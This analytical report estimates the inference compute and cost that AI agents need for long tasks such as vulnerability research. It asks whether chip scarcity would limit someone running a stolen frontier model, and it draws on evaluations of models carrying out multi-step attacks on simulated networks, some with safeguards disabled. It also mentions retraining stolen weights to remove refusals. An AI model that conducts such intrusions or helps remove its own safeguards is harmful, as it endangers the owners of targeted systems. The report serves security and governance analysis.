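# How Much Computing Power Do AI Agents Need for High-Value Tasks Such as Vulnerability Research?

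## The claim that a stolen model needs only a few running copies

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding assistants, consist mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which a program works through an enormous amount of text and adjusts them until the model predicts the text well. Whoever has the finished file of weights can run the model on their own hardware without the developer knowing. The US research organisation RAND (2024) knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had already leaked and could not be recovered.

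Running a model takes specialised chips, and not everyone can get them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recounts that both the Biden and the Trump administrations restricted AI chip exports to China. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a lack of advanced chips is the main thing holding them back, according to 2026 testimony on the Hudson Institute's website. People who worry about model theft often make what this report calls the few-copies argument, that a chip shortage would hardly limit a thief because some of the most dangerous uses of a stolen model need only a few running copies.

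### Training a model and running it

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words are about four tokens, and developers measure and price a model's work by the token. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computing power this takes is called inference compute.

Training takes far more computation than inference, mainly because it processes far more tokens, with trillions in a single run. It also takes about six arithmetic operations per token for every weight in use, compared with about two for inference, because the hardware must also calculate how to change each weight. Developers then add a second training stage, reinforcement learning, to teach the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

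Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. For a model with 100 billion weights in use, 10²⁶ operations is enough for about 500 trillion tokens of inference, or 500 billion replies of 1,000 tokens each, ignoring the extra work that very long texts require. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 8,000 years to complete a training run of that size and half a second to produce one reply. Real chips generate text more slowly because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, but the gap is still enormous.

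RAND's report put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Developers' spending has grown a great deal since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

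### The argument in steps

In what follows, a copy means one stream of work by a running model. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Theft skips the cost of training.
2. Some harmful uses need only a few copies running at once.
3. Each use takes very little computing power.
4. So a shortage of AI chips would not prevent those uses.

RAND's report argues that attackers who steal a model's weights don't have to train it. They need only compute for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which they may be able to infer from the weights. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND center that produced the report, made the same case in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo added that a thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to drop its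 refusals. Deploying the model takes some machine learning skill, which Nevo counted among the minor obstacles. Rising training budgets have, if anything, strengthened the premise that theft skips training.

How many copies a thief needs depends on the purpose of the theft. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* considers a range of motives, which differ widely in how much the model would be used. A thief who sold public access to the model would have to compete with the original developer on price, and Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia has the chips for that. Someone who removes the safeguards to get help developing a weapon has no customers to serve. The few-copies argument applies only to low-volume uses like this, where the value comes from a few excellent results. It does not apply to a state that wants to supply a whole economy with a stolen model, for example.

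The best-known statement of the premise that running a model is cheap comes from the same interview, dated 1 August 2024. Nevo told Rodriguez that running a large language model usually costs under half a cent per 1,000 tokens, and called the compute involved "negligible". RAND's report gives the same figure. This was a reasonable description of how people used models in mid-2024, and should be read as a description of that period.

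*Small models, big threats* (2026), a more recent study by Puri, also at RAND, estimates the compute needed for a set of harmful campaigns. It starts from historical cases, including a disinformation campaign around the Brexit vote and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. The study breaks each campaign into pieces of text, image and audio, measures the compute for each kind of piece on a V100 (an Nvidia chip from 2017), and simulates the total over a range of assumptions. Ten V100s provided more compute than the upper estimate for every campaign, and a buyer could find them on eBay for thousands of dollars.

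Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion weights and conceded that nobody has fully proven such models good enough for the job. A stolen frontier model is much larger, so the ten-chip figure does not apply to it. Still, the few-copies argument looks sound for this kind of work. A fake post or a cloned voice message is a single short output, so the total computing power needed is the number of outputs times the small amount each one takes.

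### From answers to agents

At half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, a thief who asked a stolen model a hundred questions would spend around fifty cents if each question and its answer took about 1,000 tokens. Six weeks after the interview appeared, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and whose score on a difficult mathematics test rose with the inference compute it used. Agents increased the compute used per task even more.

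An agent is a model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model scaffolding. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as all the fixed code around the model's weights, including the fixed instructions at the start of every call to the model. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt until the agent stops.

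The loop uses up tokens because a model keeps no memory between calls. The scaffold resends the whole conversation each time, so token use grows with both the number of calls and the amount of text resent in each one (*FlowPlan*, 2026). To measure the effect, Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems from GitHub (*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 2026). An average agent task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding question answered in one go, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code.

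If the single question takes 1,000 tokens, the agent's task takes 3.5 million, and at Nevo's rate the price rises from half a cent to $17.50. That is probably too high, because most of those tokens are old text that the model rereads, and providers charge less for such text when they have kept the results of processing it (prompt caching). Even with caching, Bai and colleagues found agent tasks far more expensive. Their problems were also small. Experts judged that only three of the 500 would take a professional developer more than four hours, and a serious attack could easily involve longer work.

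A cost of $17.50 is no barrier to a criminal group, let alone a state. But the measurement shows that "negligible" was a judgement about the cost of producing answers, and it doesn't automatically apply to work where one attempt takes millions of tokens and most attempts may fail. Ord (2025) had already pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a thief would still have to pay for inference, but the size of that payment is an empirical question.

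### What a campaign costs

Let a campaign be all the work that goes into getting the results someone wants. Its cost in computing power is a product of four factors:

**compute for a campaign = tokens per run × runs per success × successes wanted × compute per token**

This identity is true by definition, but it is useful because each factor depends on different things. Tokens per run depend on how long the agent works and how its scaffold handles old text. Runs per success depend on how hard the task is for the model, and the number of successes wanted depends on the operator's aims. Compute per token depends on the model's size and how much of the text is cached, so it has to be averaged over fresh and re-read tokens. A price such as Nevo's half a cent is only a proxy for compute per token, because a developer's price reflects the developer's chips and how fully they are used. A thief may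 have older chips that sit idle half the time.

Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in several of them can produce a very large change in the total. Suppose a thief wants ten successes. If each is the answer to a 1,000-token question and the model always gets it right, the campaign takes 10,000 tokens and costs five cents at Nevo's rate. If each needs an agent run of 3.5 million tokens and only one run in twenty succeeds (an invented figure), the campaign takes 700 million tokens and costs $3,500. The second campaign uses 70,000 times as many tokens as the first, but for the model with 100 billion weights in use, it still takes only about a millionth of the computing used in a training run of 10²⁶ operations. So the premise that the work takes little computing can be wrong by four or five orders of magnitude and the conclusion may still hold, depending on what hardware the thief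 has.

Cost per success is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In the example it is $350, although a successful run costs only $17.50. When runs succeed independently with probability *p*, a success takes 1/*p* runs on average. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because repeated runs will not help if the task is beyond the model's ability.

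A published cost is too low if it counts only the successful runs, because it leaves out the failed ones, which can also be longer. Bai and colleagues found that the Chinese model Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, while OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than half a million more. If an experiment has no successes, its cost per success is undefined. Fifty failures in fifty runs suggest, at the usual 95% confidence, a success rate below about 6%, which means at least 17 runs per success, with no upper limit.

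Vulnerability research (finding software flaws that an attacker could use) and exploit development (writing code that uses them) are the best test of the few-copies argument. Both are low-volume uses, since a single good result can be worth a great deal, but they also require long agent runs that often fail. The flaw may be a zero-day, which the software's maker does not know about, or an n-day, which someone has disclosed but some users have not patched.

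### Total compute and copies running at once

The identity gives a total, whereas the few-copies argument is about how many copies run at once. For a given total, fewer copies take longer. The campaign of 700 million tokens consists of 200 runs. If each run lasts three hours, 200 copies finish the campaign in three hours, ten copies in two and a half days, and one copy in 25 days, all using the same number of tokens.

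Ord describes this trade-off from the developer's side. The chips that trained a frontier model can then run "millions" of copies of it, by the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If each task comes to need 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle 1% as many tasks at once or, roughly equivalently, the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Either way, they do a hundredth as much work per day. A developer that drops from millions of copies to tens of thousands still has plenty, but a thief with a couple of servers would have to wait much longer for the same work.

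In one sense, then, a patient user always needs only a few copies. Chip scarcity limits how much work gets done by a given date, so it prevents a use only where the date matters, as it often does for software flaws. An n-day loses value as users install the patch, and somebody else may find and report a zero-day first. Nevo argued in the interview that a model able to do something terrible stays able to do it after better models appear. The model does keep its abilities, but its attacks may no longer work if defenders have already used the better models to repair their software.

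Each step of a run depends on the one before, so adding chips beyond those needed for one copy per run does little to produce a result sooner. However long the thief is willing to wait, the first copy needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. According to RAND in 2024, the weights of frontier models already took up terabytes. Holding them requires at least one node, a server that typically has eight AI chips, and perhaps several nodes. The same machines can run many copies at once, so a second copy, and quite possibly a tenth, needs no additional chips.

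## Why one agent run consumes so many tokens

### One run, turn by turn

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles a request. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, some facts about the computer it will work on, and the request itself. The model reads this and writes out its reasoning, which the user sees only in summary, followed by a tool call, such as a command that displays a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the reasoning, the call and the contents of the file to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool.

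Each pass through this loop is a turn. The tool call is often a line or two, but the hidden reasoning before it can be long. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed models up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call. The tool's output can range from a single word to a whole file or a long log of failed tests. Even so, a turn usually adds little compared with what the model reads, because the model rereads the entire history each turn.

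### Why the total grows with the square of the number of turns

Suppose a run starts with a prompt of S tokens, each turn adds a tokens, and the run lasts n turns. The model reads S tokens on turn 1, S + a on turn 2, S + 2a on turn 3, and so on. What turn 1 added comes up again on all n − 1 later turns, what turn 2 added on n − 2 of them, and these numbers sum to n(n − 1)/2. Over the whole run:

**tokens read = nS + a × n(n − 1)/2**

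A run that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per turn for 400 turns contains about 0.8 million tokens of new text. The model processes about 164 million tokens in total, or each token about 200 times on average. With 200 turns, it would process about 42 million. Doubling the number of turns in a long run therefore nearly quadruples the tokens processed.

An increase of 2,000 tokens per turn is realistic for coding. In *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*, the developer baarse logged prompt sizes and found that after the history was cut back, the prompt typically grew by about 1,800 tokens per call over the next 20 calls, and by about 1,100 per call over the next hundred. The job used 3.3 billion tokens over 25,383 tool calls, or about 130,000 tokens per call.

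The number of turns is much harder to predict. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model four times on the same problem, the run with the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run with the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. In the runs that used more tokens, the model went back to view and edit the same files more often. Such repetition wastes tokens on the extra turns and again on every later turn, when the model rereads what they added. Token use also varies between models. On the circuit-design tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.2 million tokens per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.3 averaged 34.5 million and got a much lower score.

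### Reading, writing and rereading

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic to read a token as to write one, but reading uses the chip much more efficiently. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it fetches the model's weights from memory. When writing, the model produces one token at a time, since each depends on the one before, and the chip must fetch the weights again for every token. Developers therefore charge more for output. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for nine models, with output costing between two and six times as much as input. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million tokens read, which matches Nevo's figure of half a cent per thousand, and $25 per million written.

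Prompt caching further reduces the computation needed for text that the model has already processed. For each token, the model computes a set of intermediate numbers, called keys and values, and uses them when it processes later tokens. If the server keeps these numbers, the model has to process only the 2,000 tokens that the last turn added.

The cache works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Codex therefore adds to the end of the history and avoids changing anything earlier. Bolin recalls a bug that made the cache useless by listing the agent's tools in an inconsistent order. Providers also delete the stored numbers after five minutes to a day, according to *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026). If a tool takes too long to finish, the agent's history may be billed at full price again.

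With cache hits, the model's weights process each of the 0.8 million new tokens once, so this part of the computation grows linearly with the conversation. The model also compares each new token with all the stored ones, which makes the number of comparisons grow quadratically. With a history of several hundred thousand tokens, these comparisons can take more arithmetic than the weights do. Bolin writes that the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with cache hits, but this is true only of the work done with the weights. The customer's bill also grows quadratically, because providers charge for the cached history on every turn, though at a lower rate.

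*Cost Rollup* itemises the bill for a project with one coordinating agent and 58 workers, which used 1.13 billion tokens and cost $3,879. Rereading cached text made up 94.5% of the tokens but only 41% of the cost, because it was billed at a tenth of the normal input price. Storing new text in the cache made up another 38% of the cost. The text the agents wrote was less than 1% of the tokens but a fifth of the cost. With all input at the normal price, the bill would have been about $17,500, so caching saved 78%. Lumer and colleagues measured savings of 41% to 80% by comparing four models on web research with and without caching.

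A thief can save computing power by caching, just as a provider does. Free software for running models includes caching, although the stored numbers take up chip memory. A token count that includes rereading is therefore a poor measure of computing power by itself. In the worked example, the model processes only 0.5% of the 164 million tokens from scratch.

### Compaction

A long run will outgrow the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. By the last turn in the example, the prompt is about 808,000 tokens long, which fits only in the largest windows. The usual remedy is compaction. When the history passes a certain threshold, the scaffold has the model summarise it and replaces it with the summary. McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold at 130,000 tokens.

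If the scaffold in the example does the same and restarts each time with 30,000 tokens of instructions and summary, the prompt ranges between 30,000 and 130,000 tokens. The 400 turns then take a little over 31 million tokens instead of 164 million. More importantly, once compaction has begun, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns rather than to its square.

Here is what the example would cost at Opus 4.7's prices, if the model itself writes a quarter of what each turn adds, cached text costs a tenth of the input price, and storing new text costs 25% extra:

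| Method | Tokens processed | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 164 million | $820 |
| Caching only | 164 million | $90 |
| Compaction only | 31 million | $165 |
| Both | 31 million | $30 |

So the same 400 turns can cost $820 or $30 depending on the scaffold, before any difference in the model or the task.

Real agents behave much like this. In baarse's log, compaction typically cut the prompt from about 244,000 tokens to 26,000, and a hundred calls later it had grown back to 139,000. In *Context as a Tool* (2025), an agent that condensed its history more often kept its prompt near 35,000 tokens, while an ordinary loop quickly filled the context window. But a summary leaves things out, so an agent may have to reopen a file or repeat an experiment that its summary omitted.

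### How much more than a chat?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Bai and colleagues report that agents use 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, which is 300 times Anthropic's figure for agents.

Much of the gap may come from the length of the runs. Anthropic instructs its research system to use three to ten tool calls for a simple factual question. With the same starting prompt and growth as in the example, a ten-turn run contains 30,000 tokens of text and processes 190,000, only about six times as many. Software repairs take more turns, so rereading makes up more of the total. The counting method also matters. Bai and colleagues counted every reread token, cached or not, but Anthropic does not explain how it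 counted. Applying such a multiple to another task requires knowing how long the runs were and which tokens were counted.

In Anthropic's multi-agent system, a lead agent divides a question among subagents, each with its own history, which should reduce rereading. If the work divides cleanly, ten agents working for 40 turns each would process about 20 million tokens, compared with 164 million for one agent working for 400 turns. Anthropic's multi-agent systems still used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, presumably because they searched much more.

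### Human working time as a guide

The time a skilled person would take to do a job may help estimate how many tokens an agent would need, without running the agent. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compares the two across 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity exercises. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens any agent it observed had used to succeed. This minimum rose with human time, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

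These figures are minimums across 20 models for the software tasks and 11 for the cybersecurity tasks, so they are a lower limit, not an estimate of what each success requires.

AISI adds that the relation is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but doesn't specify which variable the exponent applies to. The natural reading, that tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, is inconsistent with the rounded figures. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1.0 would mean 2,400 times as many tokens, but going from thousands to billions is an increase of about a million times. If the figures are read as exactly a thousand, a million and a billion, the exponent is about 1.7 between a minute and an hour and 1.9 between an hour and a week.

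If human time instead grows as a power of tokens, the same figures imply an exponent of 0.53 to 0.59. This is still outside AISI's range but much closer, and "thousands" is imprecise enough to allow a higher exponent. An exponent of 0.7, for example, would fit 15,000 tokens for a minute's work, about 5 million for an hour's and a billion for a week's. So the exponent most likely describes human time as a function of tokens, though only the low end of AISI's range fits the figures. On that reading, tokens grow as human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4, and a task that takes a human twice as long needs between 2 and 2.7 times as many tokens.

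That would also fit how the loop works. If the number of turns is proportional to human time, the exponent will be close to 2 on long tasks for an agent that keeps its whole history, and close to 1 for one that compacts regularly.

For any single task, though, human time is a poor guide to token use. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. By the rounded figures it should need around 270 million tokens, but the smallest budget at which a model finished it was about 30 million. Bai and colleagues found only a modest correlation (0.32) between experts' difficulty ratings and tokens used. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Their problems mostly ranged from minutes to a few hours, a much narrower range than AISI's, and a trend that is clear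 between a minute and a week can easily be hard to detect over that range.

The figure of billions of tokens for a week looks too high in any case. Desai and colleagues tested agents on 20 software projects, such as rewriting a large program in another language, and estimated that each would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. The 1,300 runs averaged 27.2 million tokens and the largest used 877 million, so every success took less than a billion. Most runs failed, and even the best combination of model and scaffold solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. The time limit of two to ten hours per run may have stopped some that would have succeeded with more tokens.

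### Two large projects and their bills

Most coding benchmarks are too small or too tightly capped to show what a long run costs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. Epoch AI developed *MirrorCode* with METR to fix this, and released it in June 2026. An agent gets a working program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. In the original experiments, each attempt could use up to 1 billion tokens, and more for the largest programs. For the current leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

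Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions failed only one of 2,001 tests, on a minor command. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same work without AI help. At Opus 4.7's list prices, $251 would have bought only about 500 million tokens even if every token were cached, at 50 cents per million. That is again well below billions of tokens for a week's work. The model may have seen gotree's code in training, which would have made the job easier, although Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results.

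A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days with only one copy of the agent running. A second copy would have helped only if the task could be split.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early 2026 project at Anthropic on splitting a job among agents. Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session.

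Every session began with an empty history, and the agents left notes in files for the next ones. Starting with an empty history limits rereading, as compaction does, but each new agent had to spend a lot of time getting oriented. Carlini also had the test programs print only a few lines and send the rest to a log file, which kept useless output out of the prompts.

The published count of 2 billion input tokens probably leaves out most of the rereading. If Opus 4.6 cost the same as Opus 4.7, 2 billion tokens of fresh input and 140 million of output would cost $13,500, which is $6,500 less than the bill. At 50 cents per million, that difference would pay for 13 billion cached tokens, though higher rates for long prompts could account for some of it. Output is also 6.5% of the published total, compared with under 1% in *Cost Rollup*, which suggests that much of the cached text is missing from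 the count. The true total could be several times higher.

Running more agents did not always speed up the work. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by having an established compiler compile most of Linux, so that each agent had different files to debug.

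Even with only 16 copies, the bill was about four million times the half cent that Nevo quoted for 1,000 tokens.

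## How success rises with the token budget

A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a run may use before the scaffold stops it. In the campaign identity, raising the budget increases tokens per run but may reduce runs per success, because the scaffold stops fewer runs before the agent has finished. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the success rate rises with the budget.

### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens per run

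Evaluators limit token budgets to keep their tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 these limits made little difference to scores, because agents tended to lose track of their work or get stuck after a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. AISI ran the study with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models.

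AISI and Irregular each ran frontier models from before and during that month on a selection of their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI compacted the agents' histories to make such long runs possible, and Irregular did something similar. Older and newer models both solved more tasks with the larger budgets. The newer models gained more, and could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allow.

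When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the models solved another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. That would be about six tasks if the percentage refers to the 71 cyber tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' later reanalysis of AISI's results. AISI considers its samples large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

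The long runs were cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on most hard ones, and was close to $100 on a few tasks. At Opus 4.7's input price, 50 million tokens would cost $250. Caching probably explains much of the difference, and many runs must have stopped early.

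### Equal gains for each doubling

AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per run. In other words, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens helps as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, although the second increase takes 25 times as many extra tokens. If p(B) is the success rate at budget B, and g is the gain per doubling, then starting from some known budget B₀:

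**p(B) = p(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)**

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A budget 25 times as large is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. If every run spends its full budget, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens with the smaller budget (2 million ÷ 0.05) and about 167 million with the larger one (50 million ÷ 0.30), or about four times as many.

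Assuming that the curve is exactly logarithmic, the same two points give the success rate at other budgets:

| Token budget per run | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10.4% | 39 million |
| 8 million | 15.8% | 51 million |
| 16 million | 21.2% | 76 million |
| 32 million | 26.5% | 121 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

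Tokens per success first fall and then rise as the budget grows, with a minimum of about 37 million at a budget just under 3 million. Doubling the budget reduces tokens per success only if it more than doubles the success rate. When each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points, that stops being true as soon as the success rate passes 5.4%. The model still fails about 19 times out of 20 at that point, so the budget that minimizes tokens per success can be one at which the model looks quite incapable.

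The figure of 167 million is somewhat too high, because a run that succeeds can stop before it has used its whole budget. If the curve also describes when the successes occur, the average run with a 50-million-token limit uses about 39 million tokens, which works out to about 129 million tokens per success. Early stopping makes almost no difference to the short runs.

### The measured cost per success

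AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success at a range of budgets, using their own runs on difficult tasks. In both cases, the cost fell and then rose as the budget increased. When the budget is very low, hardly any runs last long enough to succeed, so nearly all the spending goes on failures. When it is very high, much of the extra spending goes on runs that will never succeed, because the agent has made a fatal mistake, is following a dead end or has met a problem it can't solve. AISI recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, since a figure taken at an arbitrary budget can make an attack look more expensive than it needs to be.

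A thief who would be happy with any ten flaws in a large collection of programs can keep the runs short, take the easy successes and skip the rest. But a thief who needs to break into one particular system has to use as many tokens as that takes, and won't know how many in advance.

Even at the expensive end of the curve, a success costs little. If a run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs $10 on average and 30% of runs succeed, a success costs about $33. The 30% is only an illustration, but even at 3%, a success would cost about $330.

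### Tasks that short runs cannot solve

The table's success rates are averages over many tasks, so they don't show whether many short runs would do better than one long run. Suppose each task has a 5% chance of success in a run of 2 million tokens. Then 25 short runs, which use 50 million tokens in total, succeed at least once on 72% of tasks, compared with 30% for a single long run. But if the model always solves the same 5% of tasks within 2 million tokens and never solves the others in a run that short, 25 short runs still solve only 5%.

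Real collections of tasks lie in between, and the 8% of AISI's tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens are close to the hopeless case. The cost per success of a 2-million-token run is undefined for any of these tasks. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, is a clearer example. AISI saw no model finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so even a thousand runs of 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed.

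A new run starts from zero, which is a problem for a task like breaking into a network. The task takes many steps, and a later step may depend on a password or access that the agent gained earlier. A scaffold can carry notes from one run to the next, as Carlini's compiler project did, but a chain of short runs that share notes is in effect one long run and uses as many tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same total number of tokens. They used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The ten runs did better only once the total reached somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens. Below that, each of the ten was too short to get far.

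### Attacks on simulated networks

Most of AISI's cyber tasks are small exercises that each test one skill, but a cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested seven models on two cyber ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a corporate network (The Last Ones) and one with a 7-step attack on an industrial network (Cooling Tower). Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the models' progress by up to 59%.

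The 59% gain is relative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps with 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so a 59% gain would mean it had completed about ten steps with 10 million. The tenfold increase in tokens would then have added about six steps, which would be of little use to an attacker who needed to complete all 32.

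Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

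Ten runs are too few to rank the models confidently, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. As a rough guide, if each of the ten runs uses at most 100 million tokens, three successes work out to at most 333 million tokens per success, and six successes to at most 167 million. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, a complete attack would cost between $140 and $280, although Anthropic may well charge more for Mythos Preview.

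It is less clear whether even larger budgets would help. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview kept progressing up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected this to continue. McFadyen and colleagues tested the newer version and found that its progress had levelled off. They counted a model as levelled off if, between half the budget and the full budget, its progress rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, three of the five models they compared were still improving. The other model that had levelled off was the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did so after much less progress, probably because the next steps were too hard for it.

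Mythos Preview levelled off near the top of the scale, where it had little room to improve. But if four in ten runs were still failing after the average had stopped rising, some of them were probably stuck and would not have succeeded with more tokens.

The ranges were also easier than many real networks. No defenders were watching, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent could use its tokens on trial and error. Against a defended network, an attacker might have to work more slowly or might lose access partway through, and the token counts don't measure how often that would happen.

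### A harder network in December 2026

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its finished runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

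Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate above about 78%, or at most 1.3 runs per success. For this model and this network, failures therefore add little to the compute needed per success, which is close to that of a single run. In AISI's example, by contrast, even the long runs failed 70% of the time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error in the test gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as a thief might do with a stolen model, and again no security team was monitoring the network. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

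Real software can be much harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges and found several zero-days that the older model had missed, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, the top level. Irregular adds that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper at equal token prices. That comparison leaves out failed runs, including every run on the unsolved challenges.

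### Time horizons at different budgets

Another way to measure a budget's effect is by the length of the tasks a model can complete with it. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI normally measures this horizon with only 2.5 million tokens per task, to compare models across several years. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on that budget was 16 minutes.

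AISI's July 2026 study estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. So 20 times as many tokens made the horizon six or seven times as long, and doubling the horizon took about three times as many tokens. This is slightly more than the two to 2.7 times suggested by the relation between the time a task takes humans and the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, as one would expect when success is required 80% of the time.

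The 14-hour figure is uncertain because, in May, the longest task in AISI's collection would take an expert only 12 hours. Only six tasks would take eight hours or longer, and experts had estimated the human times for most of the tasks. AISI also said in May that the best models succeeded so often without the limit of 2.5 million tokens that it couldn't calculate a horizon.

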